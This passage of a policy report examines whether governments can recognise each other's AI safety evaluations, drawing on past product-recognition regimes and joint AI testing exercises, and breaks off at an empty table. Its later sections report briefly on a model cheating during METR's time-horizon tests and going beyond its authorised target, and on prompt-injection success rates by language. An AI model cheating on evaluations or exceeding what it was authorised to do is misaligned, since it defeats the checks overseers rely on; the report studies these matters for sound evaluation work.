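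Both lists include the companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face. Stanciuc lists ten companies and the Dutch government lists nine, leaving out Japan's Sakana AI.

The missing signatories matter more for recognition. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The European Union is not on the Dutch list, so the body that enforces the AI Act's rules for frontier models has made no promise under the call. Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear in both the White House accord and the Paris call. Each could give the same auditor's report to the US government and the Paris signatories, but neither commitment obliges anyone to accept it.

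Critics focused on enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the declaration's contents, but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. Stanciuc also noted the lack of shared risk limits. Governments with different limits can still share a report's findings, but France would learn little from a Canadian conclusion that a model is safe enough unless it knew which limit Canada had applied.

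### How governments rely on foreign evaluations without recognising them

Jurisdictions often rely informally on one another's evaluations, and the best examples come from the British institute. When Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release, the institute was the only non-American body with access to assess its safety, according to CEPA. Within a week, the institute had published an evaluation warning that the model could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. Other governments had no comparable public assessment, so the British one became their best source.

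A foreign evaluation can also change the product. CEPA reports that the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have let users get help with biological weapons, and that all were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. Users in Brazil or India benefited from that work, although neither country had accepted a British certificate or needed to know about the tests.

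Governments can rely in the same way on a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, or on the results of a joint test. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the international network of public institutes, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US but not China, completed its first guidance on good practice in July. The guidance helps members understand each other's work but does not require them to accept it.

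If an agreement legally required Canada to accept the British report, Canada would need grounds for rejecting it, and the developer could object if Canada had none. Under informal reliance, Canada needs no grounds to ignore the report. The developer gains speed and perhaps some goodwill, but it cannot plan a release assuming that one evaluation will be enough.

Informal reliance also has few safeguards against a weak evaluation. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with AI companies or what their reports must contain, and that system cards can give little detail about how the developer got its results. Some organisations have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, under which they disclose their testing conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, made such a disclosure about its evaluation of OpenAI's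 Astra model. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days for the evaluation, but it received four. AEF-1 describes at least 20 as often necessary. SecureBio had already narrowed its assessment to fit the time.

A regulator who reads that disclosure can give the findings less weight, but one who sees only a system card's statement that an outside organisation tested the model might give them too much. The danger grows as more governments depend on the same few evaluators, because one rushed or mistaken report can mislead all of them. CEPA's article strongly favours the British institute but acknowledges that the institute does not cover every kind of risk. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, doubts that any single evaluator could set global standards.

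### An index that barely measures recognition

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, scores 24 countries on 22 indicators. Contributors to the project included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. One indicator tries to score how ready countries are for mutual recognition of certification, combined with dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. On this indicator, fewer than 30 per cent of the countries, so at most seven, reached the top two of five tiers, S and A, which the study describes as "relatively stable arrangements". By comparison, 14 reached those tiers for taking part in international bodies, standards work and the sharing of evaluation methods.

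Researchers answered six yes-or-no questions about each country for the recognition indicator:

- whether its national accreditation body has signed one of the two main international recognition arrangements for accreditation
- whether it has a regulatory cooperation agreement or joint statement with another country that involves AI
- whether it has a mechanism for cross-border complaints or disputes about AI
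- whether it has joined in cross-border investigations, enforcement or information cooperation on AI since 2024
- whether its courts or authorities have issued decisions on foreign AI providers since 2024
- whether it reviews cross-border AI services for compliance or market access

Only the first question concerns recognition of assessments, and it isn't specific to AI. It refers to arrangements that let accreditation bodies trust each other's work on many kinds of laboratories and certifiers, most of which have never worked with a frontier model. So a "yes" does not mean that the country accepts foreign evaluations of AI.

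The scoring weakens the link further, because a country can reach tier A, and so have "relatively stable arrangements", without taking part in any recognition arrangement. Tier A requires a "yes" to the fourth and fifth questions and to either the third or the sixth. The top tier, S, requires a "yes" to all six. A country that had signed an accreditation arrangement and a cooperation agreement but met none of the other four conditions would fall into the lowest tier.

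The figure of under 30 per cent is therefore better evidence about cross-border enforcement than about recognition. The study also relied on public documents, and counted an arrangement as absent if researchers found no evidence of it in the listed sources. Its cut-off was 31 August 2026, before the UK–Canada renewal, the White House accord and the Paris call. Its sample leaves out several Paris signatories, including Norway, Finland and the Netherlands.

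The study's recommendations fit the legal position better than its score does. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest that countries begin by exchanging methods and testing models together, and only gradually explore recognising each other's evaluation results.

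## What has made mutual recognition work or fail for other products?

Mutual recognition has worked best where the authority relying on a foreign assessment has itself examined the foreign assessor and can still refuse a result. It has failed where regulators did not want the agreement trade officials had signed, or where one side had no outside assessment to offer. In the Swiss case, recognition lapsed over a political dispute unrelated to the products.

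### Common Criteria: security certificates with a ceiling

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards and firewalls. A vendor describes the security features it claims for its product, an independent laboratory tests them, and a certification body issues a certificate. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) says certification usually takes six months to a year and cites an average cost of about $250,000 over a certification's life.

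Governments accept each other's certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Some members issue and accept certificates, while others only accept them. Cyprus joined as an accepting member in August 2025, bringing the total to 36, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. There were 17 issuing schemes in 2021, so about half the members appear to rely on other members' work. This saves a small country the expense of laboratories and specialists but leaves it with few people who could recognise a poor evaluation.

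The standard has seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, and the higher ones require a deeper examination of the design and more skilled attempts to break in. The previous version of the arrangement required members to recognise certificates up to EAL4 for any product. Since 2014, they have had to recognise them only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the evaluation followed a "collaborative" protection profile, which is a set of requirements and test activities that governments, vendors and laboratories from several countries have agreed for one type of product. Members lowered the general limit largely because they wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce, which is harder when more depends on the evaluator's judgement.

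When a certificate exceeds the limit, other members still recognise its results up to the limit, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from BSI, the German certification authority. A German smart card certified at EAL5 without a collaborative profile would thus count as EAL2 in Canada. Some European countries recognise higher levels among themselves under a separate arrangement, SOG-IS, which CCUF's *Who recognizes CC certificates?* also describes.

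Members check each other's certification bodies. Experts from existing schemes observe a newcomer's staff during real evaluations before it may issue certificates that the others must recognise, and they periodically reassess established schemes. The accepting members benefit from these checks without having to run them.

The national security exception in Article 3 of the arrangement lets a member decline a certificate if recognising it would conflict with the member's law, particularly if the product will protect classified information. The refusal applies only to that use. France could decline a foreign firewall's certificate for its defence ministry but would still have to recognise it when a tax office buys the firewall.

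It is less clear how well this works for vendors. In a survey by Sun, Li and colleagues, 45.9 per cent of participants agreed that recognition of Common Criteria certificates was lacking among the countries where they sold their products. Only makers of IT products received this question, and about 60 answered it, so the 45.9 per cent represents about 28 people. The abstract gives 258 participants for the whole survey, while the main text gives 285 valid responses. The researchers ran the survey online from September to December 2021 and recruited people mainly through the Common Criteria conference, a users' forum, lists of certified vendors and partners of the Australian Cyber Security Centre. About 61 per cent of the full sample came from organisations operating in Australia, which issues few certificates.

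The figure is too weak to estimate how common the problem is, but the written answers help explain it. One participant complained that the United States lists a certified product for two years and Canada for five. Another asked why testing under an American cryptography standard could not count towards a Common Criteria evaluation, although the arrangement never provided for this. The United States also accepts only evaluations against protection profiles it has approved, so a foreign certificate can be valid under the arrangement and still not meet an American agency's requirements. More participants, about 61 per cent, objected that evaluation took too long compared with the life of the product, and two noted that a certificate covers a particular release while new releases keep appearing.

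### The EU–US agreement of 1998: six sectors with different fates

The 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the European Community and the United States covers telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb each other electrically), electrical safety, recreational boats, medicine manufacturing and medical devices. One general text applies to all six sectors, and each sector has an annex with its own transition period.

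The general text is cautious and, like most such agreements, leaves each side's own requirements in force. An authority in the exporting territory proposes an assessment body, and the importing side has 60 days to confirm or oppose it. If the importing side contests the body's competence with documented evidence, the body stays off the list, and a joint committee may order a check. The committee decides unanimously, with one vote for each side.

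Suspending a body is easier than listing one. A party that doubts a listed body must give its reasons in writing, and the body may respond. If the committees cannot agree within about 20 days, the suspension takes effect. Results from before the suspension normally remain valid, unless a regulator decides otherwise on grounds such as health or safety. Regulators can still recall a product or ban its import immediately, but they must explain the decision to the other party within 15 days.

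These protections produced uneven results. Mutual recognition worked in telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility, and NIST still acts as the American authority for bodies in both sectors. Their requirements are mostly measurable limits, and regulators were already used to relying on private laboratories. The United States' *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* with the EEA EFTA States (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) copied only these two sectors and recreational boats. It left out electrical safety, medicines and medical devices, which had caused the most trouble.

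European manufacturers of electrical products usually declare that their own products are safe, and authorities check them once they are on the market. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, lets employers use certain products only after a laboratory it recognises has tested and certified them. The annex was supposed to let European bodies do this work, but OSHA was reluctant to rely on European authorities' choice of laboratories. Engineers were soon discussing the annex's suspension in a mailing-list thread, *MRA US-EU*.

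The EU later asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations instead. OSHA asked for comments in 2008 and refused two years later in its *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010). Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system* reported that OSHA's head, David Michaels, defended the existing system as "reliable and cost-effective". Orgalim (2023), which represents European technology manufacturers, was still asking for an agreement under which OSHA would recognise more European bodies. It counted 37 product categories that needed the American laboratory mark.

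The medical devices annex raised a stronger objection, because private European bodies would have evaluated some devices for the FDA, the American regulator of food and medicines. TACD called this an unacceptable transfer of public duties to private companies abroad. FDA's *Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice Inspection Reports* (1998), the rule that put the annex into American regulations, suggests a smaller transfer. The importing authority may "normally endorse" a foreign report, so it keeps the final decision. Clinica's *EU/US devices trade agreement not yet awhile* reported that the parties had still not finished listing the assessment bodies. The annex never became a working route to the American market, so the dispute had little practical effect.

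TACD also argued that these agreements make the parties' rules harder to improve by tying them together. The text of the agreements only partly supports this. Each side may still choose its level of protection, but it must normally announce a relevant legal change 60 days ahead. If new assessment requirements shut out the other side's products because its assessment bodies have not yet gained recognition, the other side may suspend its own obligations, so a regulator that tightens its rules risks a trade dispute.

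### How medicine inspections finally gained recognition

Medicine inspections are the part of the 1998 agreement that failed at first and later succeeded. Inspectors visit factories to check that they follow good manufacturing practice, which includes testing raw materials and investigating faulty batches. Before mutual recognition, European and American inspectors sometimes visited the same factory in the same year, even when it had a good record.

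The two sides had already struggled over medicines during the negotiations. MD+DI, a trade magazine for device makers, reported that FDA enforcement staff worried about the leeway in the draft. The *EC-U.S. MRA Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)* nevertheless set a modest standard. It did not require identical procedures, and it treated two systems as equivalent if an inspection report from one would give the other enough information to judge whether a factory met its requirements. Even so, the FDA never fully implemented the annex.

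Congress revived the idea in 2012 with a law that let the FDA recognise foreign inspections if it found the foreign authority capable of meeting American requirements. The law also let the FDA share trade secrets about factories with foreign governments, under safeguards, without first asking each company. Without this power, the FDA would have had to withhold parts of the reports that the European authorities needed.

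The FDA then examined the national inspectorates one by one, because EU countries share the same rules but organise the work differently. The FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) describes the procedure. From 2014, FDA staff observed the EU's own audits of its inspectorates, which score each one on 78 indicators from an international inspection scheme. FDA staff also watched the inspectors at work in a factory. The FDA then made its own assessment, using samples of inspection reports, training records, conflict-of-interest policies and the authority's inventory of factories. The EU assessed the FDA in turn and accepted it in mid-2017.

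The FDA then recognised member states in stages. It had recognised seven of today's 27 when the revised annex took effect on 1 November 2017, and it added the last, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019. FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, which lists the date for each authority, shows that recognition can be partial. Malta's recognition excludes sterile drugs, biological products and some highly potent ones. Slovakia's covers only inspections of factories that make a single synthetic active ingredient for medicines taken by mouth. If the FDA had been limited to a yes or no for each country, it would have had to reject these inspectorates entirely or trust them with work it had doubts about.

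Mutual recognition with the EU let the FDA send inspectors to riskier establishments, according to Abram and Abdoo's *FDA Statement on Ensuring Patient Safety, Manufacturing Quality through EU Partnership*. More than 4,600 establishments were subject to the agency's routine inspections, three-fifths of them abroad. The Finnish regulator Fimea reports in *The EU and the USA reach a milestone on the mutual recognition* (2019) that importers no longer have to retest batches in the EU if they were made and tested in the United States, although a qualified person must still release them.

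The agreement covers routine inspections but does not require either side to approve a medicine because the other has done so. The FDA can still inspect any European factory. When a European authority finds a fault, the FDA may respond differently, because each applies its own law to the facts in the report. If two inspections of the same factory produce different observations, the FDA treats that as a reason for the inspectors to talk to each other.

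Extending the system to veterinary medicines took longer than the parties expected. The FDA recognised 16 EU member states for these medicines in May 2023. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected the other 11 to follow by July 2024, according to its *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023). The last assessments ended on 29 May 2026, according to *EMA publishes updated Q&A on EU-US MRA* (2026). By then, the FDA knew the procedure and had assessed every member state for human medicines.

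### Vehicles: recognition through a shared rulebook

The UN's 1958 Agreement on vehicle regulations goes further than the EU–US agreement, because its members assess products against common rules. For example, a manufacturer submits a type of headlamp to a national approval authority. The authority has it tested against the relevant UN Regulation and checks that the factory can produce consistent units before approving it. If Germany and Japan both apply that regulation, Japan must accept the German approval without testing the headlamp again.

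Members choose which regulations to apply. If a member finds that a product doesn't match its approved type, it can ban sales of that product until the approving country has dealt with the problem. Each approved part is marked with a circled "E" and the approving country's number, so that country is easy to identify.

The United States has not joined the agreement. Under a 1966 law, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, buys vehicles on the open market, tests some of them and can order a recall. It does not approve vehicles before sale, so it has no approvals for Germany to recognise. If the United States joined, it would also have to accept foreign approvals as proof of safety in place of a manufacturer's certification to American standards. It instead belongs to a parallel 1998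 agreement, under which countries write common technical regulations but do not recognise each other's approvals.

The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 showed the danger of depending on one approving authority. Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution only during the test. Germany had approved many of the models under the EU's related system of vehicle approval, and the other member states had to admit them. American environmental regulators exposed the deception after independent researchers measured emissions on the road. (The United States requires a government certificate for emissions, though not for safety.) The EU kept mutual recognition, but a 2018 law obliges member states to test vehicles already on the market and lets the Commission run its own tests.

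### Aviation: validation before and after the 737 MAX

Aviation authorities rely heavily on each other's work but don't simply accept each other's certificates. The authority of the country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft examines the design and issues a type certificate. Other authorities then validate it by issuing their own approval, based largely on the original work. Under the EU-US agreement, in force since 2011, each side accepts some of the other's simple approvals directly and concentrates its own review on novel or especially safety-critical features. Golberg's *Giving Regulatory Cooperation a Reality Check* counts aviation among the sectors where transatlantic cooperation has produced good results, and contrasts these with the disappointing 1998 agreement.

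The Boeing 737 MAX tested this arrangement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in 2017, and its European counterpart, EASA, validated that certification the same year. Two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

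A review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that FAA staff had not been sufficiently aware of how MCAS worked. Boeing's documents had described parts of it in different places, and the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA group that set the training requirements. Foreign authorities that relied on the FAA's work inherited these gaps, and a focused review helps little if nobody has told the reviewer that a feature is new and important.

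China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. EASA followed on 12 March, and the FAA, which had certified the aircraft, on 13 March. Other authorities had usually waited for the certifying regulator to act first.

EASA then set its own conditions for the aircraft's return. It insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself, reviewed flight controls beyond MCAS and ran its own test flights. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, and EASA did so in January 2021 with some different requirements, such as letting pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. EASA has also examined later Boeing designs more closely. It kept validation, because repeating the whole American certification would require far more engineers than it has, but changed how much of the evidence it looks at and who decides which parts deserve attention.

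### Switzerland: competent assessors, lapsed recognition

The *Agreement between the European Community and the Swiss Confederation* (2002) is one of the deepest recognition agreements for goods. Switzerland wrote much of its product law to match the EU's. In sectors where both sides treat their rules as equivalent, one assessment under either set of rules is enough for both markets. A Swiss assessment body could therefore certify medical devices for sale across the EU. The weakness of this design is that the two sides must update the corresponding chapter when the EU replaces a law.

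The EU's new Medical Device Regulation took effect on 26 May 2021. Switzerland had prepared matching legislation, but the EU would update the medical device chapter of their mutual recognition agreement only if talks progressed on a broader treaty about Swiss access to the single market. The Swiss government ended those talks on the day the regulation took effect. The EU did not update the chapter, and recognition lapsed for devices under the new law.

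The EU now treated Swiss manufacturers like those from any country without an agreement. They needed a legal representative in the EU, new labels and, for many devices, a certificate from an EU notified body. Switzerland's own notified body lost its role in the EU market, although no one had alleged that the quality of Swiss assessments had declined. Switzerland continued to accept EU certificates unilaterally because its hospitals depended on imported devices. By the end of 2024, the two sides had negotiated a wider package of agreements that would bring the chapters up to date again, but it needs Swiss ratification.

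### What economists have found about trade

The main statistical studies use gravity models, which predict trade between two countries from factors such as their economic size and distance apart. Economists test whether countries with a recognition agreement trade more in the covered products than the model would predict without one. In *Regionalism in Standards*, a World Bank study published in a journal in 2008, Maggie Chen and Aaditya Mattoo applied this method to trade by industry and compared recognition agreements with harmonised standards.

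They found that recognition agreements generally promoted trade, including trade with countries outside the agreement. The exception was agreements with restrictive rules of origin, which limit coverage to goods made in the member countries. These increased trade between members at the expense of imports from elsewhere. The Swiss agreement originally had such a rule. Article 4 limited it to products originating in the two parties, so a Korean device tested by a Swiss body would not have benefited, even though the test was the same.

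These estimates may overstate the effect of recognition agreements, because governments tend to sign them with countries they already trade with and often reduce other barriers at the same time. Companies' forecasts are even weaker evidence, because they do not measure what happened. Kim (2018), in *A study of strategy to the remove and ease TBT*, surveyed 50 heads of small and medium-sized Korean companies that export to the Gulf states. They expected their exports to grow by at least 20 to 30 per cent if Korea concluded both a free trade agreement and a recognition agreement with these countries. This forecast does not separate the effects of the two agreements. Kim also notes that Korea signed agreements on test reports with several countries, but they had a clear effect only with the United States.

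### Conditions that the cases share

A recognition agreement needs an assessment that the importing side requires and the exporting side can supply. American car safety does not meet this condition because the United States issues no approvals. Electrical safety nearly failed to meet it because European manufacturers mostly assess their own products, but Europe had competent laboratories that could have tested to OSHA's requirements.

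The arrangement there lacked a regulator that wanted it. OSHA saw little benefit in relying on European authorities and had a working system of its own. The FDA, by contrast, had many foreign factories to inspect and too few inspectors, so recognition solved a problem it already had. Formal permission was not enough, since the FDA had written the medicines annex into its regulations in 1998 and still did not use it.

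The FDA's change of mind also depended on seeing the foreign inspectors work. The Common Criteria schemes set the same condition, and observe a newcomer carrying out real evaluations. But familiarity with an assessor has limits, as the 737 MAX shows. European officials had worked with the FAA for decades and had good reason to think it competent, but they could not learn from this what the manufacturer had kept from the FAA. An authority that relies on another's assessment also needs access to the underlying evidence and enough staff to examine some of it.

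Shared requirements matter most when an authority accepts another authority's verdict. Japan can accept a German headlamp approval because both countries apply the same regulation, and Common Criteria members accept more when an evaluation follows a jointly written profile. Medicine inspections needed less agreement on requirements, because the FDA accepts a report of what inspectors saw and draws its own conclusion. A test report on an AI model is closer to the inspection report than to the headlamp approval. But a shared regulation did not protect European countries from Volkswagen's cheating, because the cars passed the agreed test.

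All the lasting arrangements let a member refuse or suspend recognition when it has doubts about safety. Members need this right because the regulator that issued a certificate may be slow to act. In March 2019, China and the EU grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose certificate they had relied on. But members can also withhold recognition for reasons unrelated to safety. The EU–US agreement requires a party that wants to suspend an assessment body to give objective reasons in writing. Swiss recognition, however, ended without any finding against an assessor, because the EU only had to leave the old chapter of its agreement with Switzerland unrevised when the law changed. A duty to update the annexes whenever the law changes, with a deadline and a transition period for existing certificates, would have made that harder.

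## Do two evaluators testing the same model reach the same result?

Two evaluators can reach similar results if they share their tasks, scoring rules and grader, but their results may differ widely if each chooses its own. Changing only the test harness raised one model's score from 63 per cent to almost 100. Mutual recognition depends on the assumption that a competent second assessor would reach much the same result as the first, so these differences matter even when every evaluator is honest and skilled.

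### A direct comparison by Singapore and South Korea

The most direct evidence comes from the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, which tested the same three models on the same 12 tasks, each using software it had built separately (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). The models worked as agents, using tools such as email and databases to carry out a task in several steps. In one task, an agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send it a summary of the previous meeting, without revealing that its own side was considering a lawsuit.

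Each institute designed six tasks and ran all 12 tasks ten times on each model. Both used the same scoring criteria and the same fourth model as an automated grader. The table shows how often an agent did everything correctly and handled all the data safely.

| Tasks | Model | Singapore's result | Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Designed by Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
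| Designed by Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Designed by Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Designed by Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Designed by Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

The two institutes' results are within five percentage points of each other in five of the six comparisons. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks. Both institutes found it safe in nearly every run, but they disagreed on how often it completed the task correctly. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one in 100 comparisons, though this gap is less surprising because it is the largest of six.

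Different step limits explain part of the remaining difference. Singapore left out 17 runs of Korea's tasks because the agent reached the step limit. Korea set its limit differently, and no run reached it. If Singapore had counted those 17 runs as failures, its results for Korea's tasks would have been 20.0, 33.3 and 16.7 per cent, all within two percentage points of Korea's.

The two evaluators also disagreed in ways the combined scores don't show. On Korea's tasks, Singapore found that Model B met the most correctness criteria, while Korea found that Model A did. For Model C on these tasks, Korea marked 19.1 per cent of the safety criteria as not applicable, because the agent never reached the step where it could have leaked anything. Singapore marked only 2.5 per cent as not applicable.

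Baek and colleagues concluded that scores are hard to reproduce with independently built software. The institutes had deliberately kept some differences. For instance, Korea's agents had to call the simulated user as a tool, while Singapore's talked to it directly. The simulated user, a language model, sometimes invented facts, such as a confirmation number for a flight that the agent had been unable to confirm.

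### What the joint testing exercises measured

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three joint exercises by the international network of public institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024, and larger groups ran the other two in February and July 2025. The United States did not take part in the July exercise.

These exercises are weaker evidence of whether institutes agree than the Singapore–Korea comparison, because members mostly divided the work instead of repeating each other's tests. They are more useful for showing which conditions change a result.

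*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual part of the February exercise. Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Institutes in other countries helped translate the prompts and judged the answers in languages they knew. On average, human reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's.

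*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores for the July exercise, which tested agents. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One agent behaved acceptably in about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the other in about 23 per cent. These results come from a single run per language, and a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks.

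Britain led the cybersecurity part, in which three members ran two open models, E and F, on 119 hacking puzzles, normally giving each model ten attempts per puzzle. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names the AI Office as one of the three, so the EU's enforcer for frontier models has run such tests itself.

The members then varied the conditions and found that rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on overall success. Doubling the amount of text the agent could process and produce added almost nothing. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, mattered for only one model. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on one set of puzzles fell by about 39 per cent. (The exercise's key findings attribute the decline to Model F, but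 the detailed results consistently show it for Model E.) In the fraud and leakage part, Korea found that temperature made no significant difference to another model. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a setting won't affect one model because it didn't affect another.

The choice of puzzles mattered most. In one set of baseline runs, Model E solved about 68 per cent of the puzzles in a collection called Intercode but only about 11 per cent of those in another, Cybench. Two evaluators who each used a different collection could therefore report different figures for the same model's "cyber capability" without either making a measurement error.

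Faults in the test environment also affected the scores. One Intercode puzzle gave the agent the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. Some of these attempts might have failed anyway, but an institute that repaired the faults could well have reported higher scores.

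### Test language and local law

Some safeguards work much less well outside English. The Japanese institute tested prompt injection, in which an attacker adds instructions meant to override the model's original ones. These attacks succeeded against one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. Against the other model, they succeeded 33 per cent of the time in Japanese and 23 per cent in English. So Japan could have learned little from a careful British evaluation in English about how often the first model would fail users in Japan.

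A model can also appear safer in a language because it is less capable in that language. Canadian reviewers found that both agents resisted malicious instructions hidden in ordinary tasks better in Farsi than in English. They suspected this was because the agents struggled to follow the hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

Even a perfect translation may not produce the same test, because countries' laws differ. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would have been lawful there.

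### Who grades the answers

Automated graders make large evaluations affordable, but they can change the result. In the February exercise, Japan compared human and automated grading of 400 answers from one model. The human reviewers judged 81 answers unacceptable and the automated grader 41, for failure rates of 20.3 and 10.3 per cent. If the legal limit were 20 per cent, the model would fail with human grading and pass with automated grading. The true gap may have been larger, because the reviewers could see the automated grades before giving their own.

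Agents are harder to grade than single answers. In the fraud and leakage tests, the automated grades differed from human grades on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Sometimes the automated grader failed to detect that an agent had started a harmful task before stopping to ask a question. Other tasks were ambiguous even to people, who had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

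Singapore and Korea later reduced this problem by replacing general criteria, such as whether an email contained sensitive information, with narrower, factual ones, such as whether it contained an API key (a password that software uses). In a sample of runs, the grader then agreed with human reviewers on 99.3 per cent of criteria in Singapore and 95.6 per cent in Korea. Most remaining disagreements concerned interpretation. When an agent never opened the files that contained sensitive data, the grader marked it safe, while the human reviewer said that nobody had tested its safety.

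### The harness and the treatment of cheating

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model must work out by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, on 3 September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent in one called the Provider Adapter. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The adapter run cost about $19,000, and the standard run about $26,000.

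The harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". The article also reports that Astra's 99.9 per cent circulated in comparisons with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how unfair such a comparison could be. It attributed a threefold improvement in Sol's scores to retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

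Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they measure different things. The standard harness is better for comparing models under the same conditions, while the adapter shows more of what Astra can do with suitable software. A government worried about cyberattacks would want the second kind of result, because a determined attacker would also look for the best harness.

Different scoring rules can produce different results from the same runs. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, it gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. If a country required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 100 hours, whether Sol needed them would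 depend on how the evaluator counted those runs.

### Effort and safeguards

Evaluators can also get different results because one works harder to bring out what the model can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this "capability elicitation". For instance, an evaluator may try several prompts to reduce refusals or help the model understand the task. Too little elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is, and too much can fit the method to one test. The guidance therefore asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

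Time limits make it likely that evaluators will put in unequal effort, so their results may differ even if neither makes a mistake. SecureBio had four days to test Astra, and a laboratory with four weeks might find a capability that SecureBio had no time to look for.

Results also depend on whether the model's safeguards are on. Tests with safeguards off measure what someone could do after bypassing them, while tests with safeguards on are closer to what ordinary users experience. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Before using this as evidence that Astra is safer, a foreign authority would need to know whether Astra's safeguards were also off.

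### How often chance alone produces opposite verdicts

Two laboratories can disagree even if they use identical methods, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In the cybersecurity exercise, Model E had mixed results on 49 per cent of the Intercode puzzles, solving them on some attempts but not others. The figure for Model F was 57 per cent.

Suppose a model leaks private data in 18 per cent of trials and the law requires a rate below 20 per cent, so the model should pass. Laboratories in Ottawa and London each run 100 independent trials and reject the model if they observe 20 or more leaks.

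The average result is 18 leaks, but the number varies from one set of trials to another. The binomial distribution, which describes repeated independent trials with two possible outcomes, gives the probability of rejection. It adds up the probabilities of every result from 20 leaks to 100:

P(20 or more leaks) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.18^k × 0.82^(100 − k), for k = 20 to 100, ≈ 0.34

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways in which k leaks can be spread over 100 trials. Each laboratory therefore has a 34 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting the model and a 66 per cent chance of passing it. They reach opposite verdicts if Ottawa rejects it and London passes it, or the reverse:

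(0.34 × 0.66) + (0.66 × 0.34) ≈ 0.45

The laboratories thus disagree about 45 per cent of the time, although neither has done anything wrong. More trials help, as the table shows.

| Trials per laboratory | Leaks needed to reject | Chance that one laboratory rejects the model | Chance of opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
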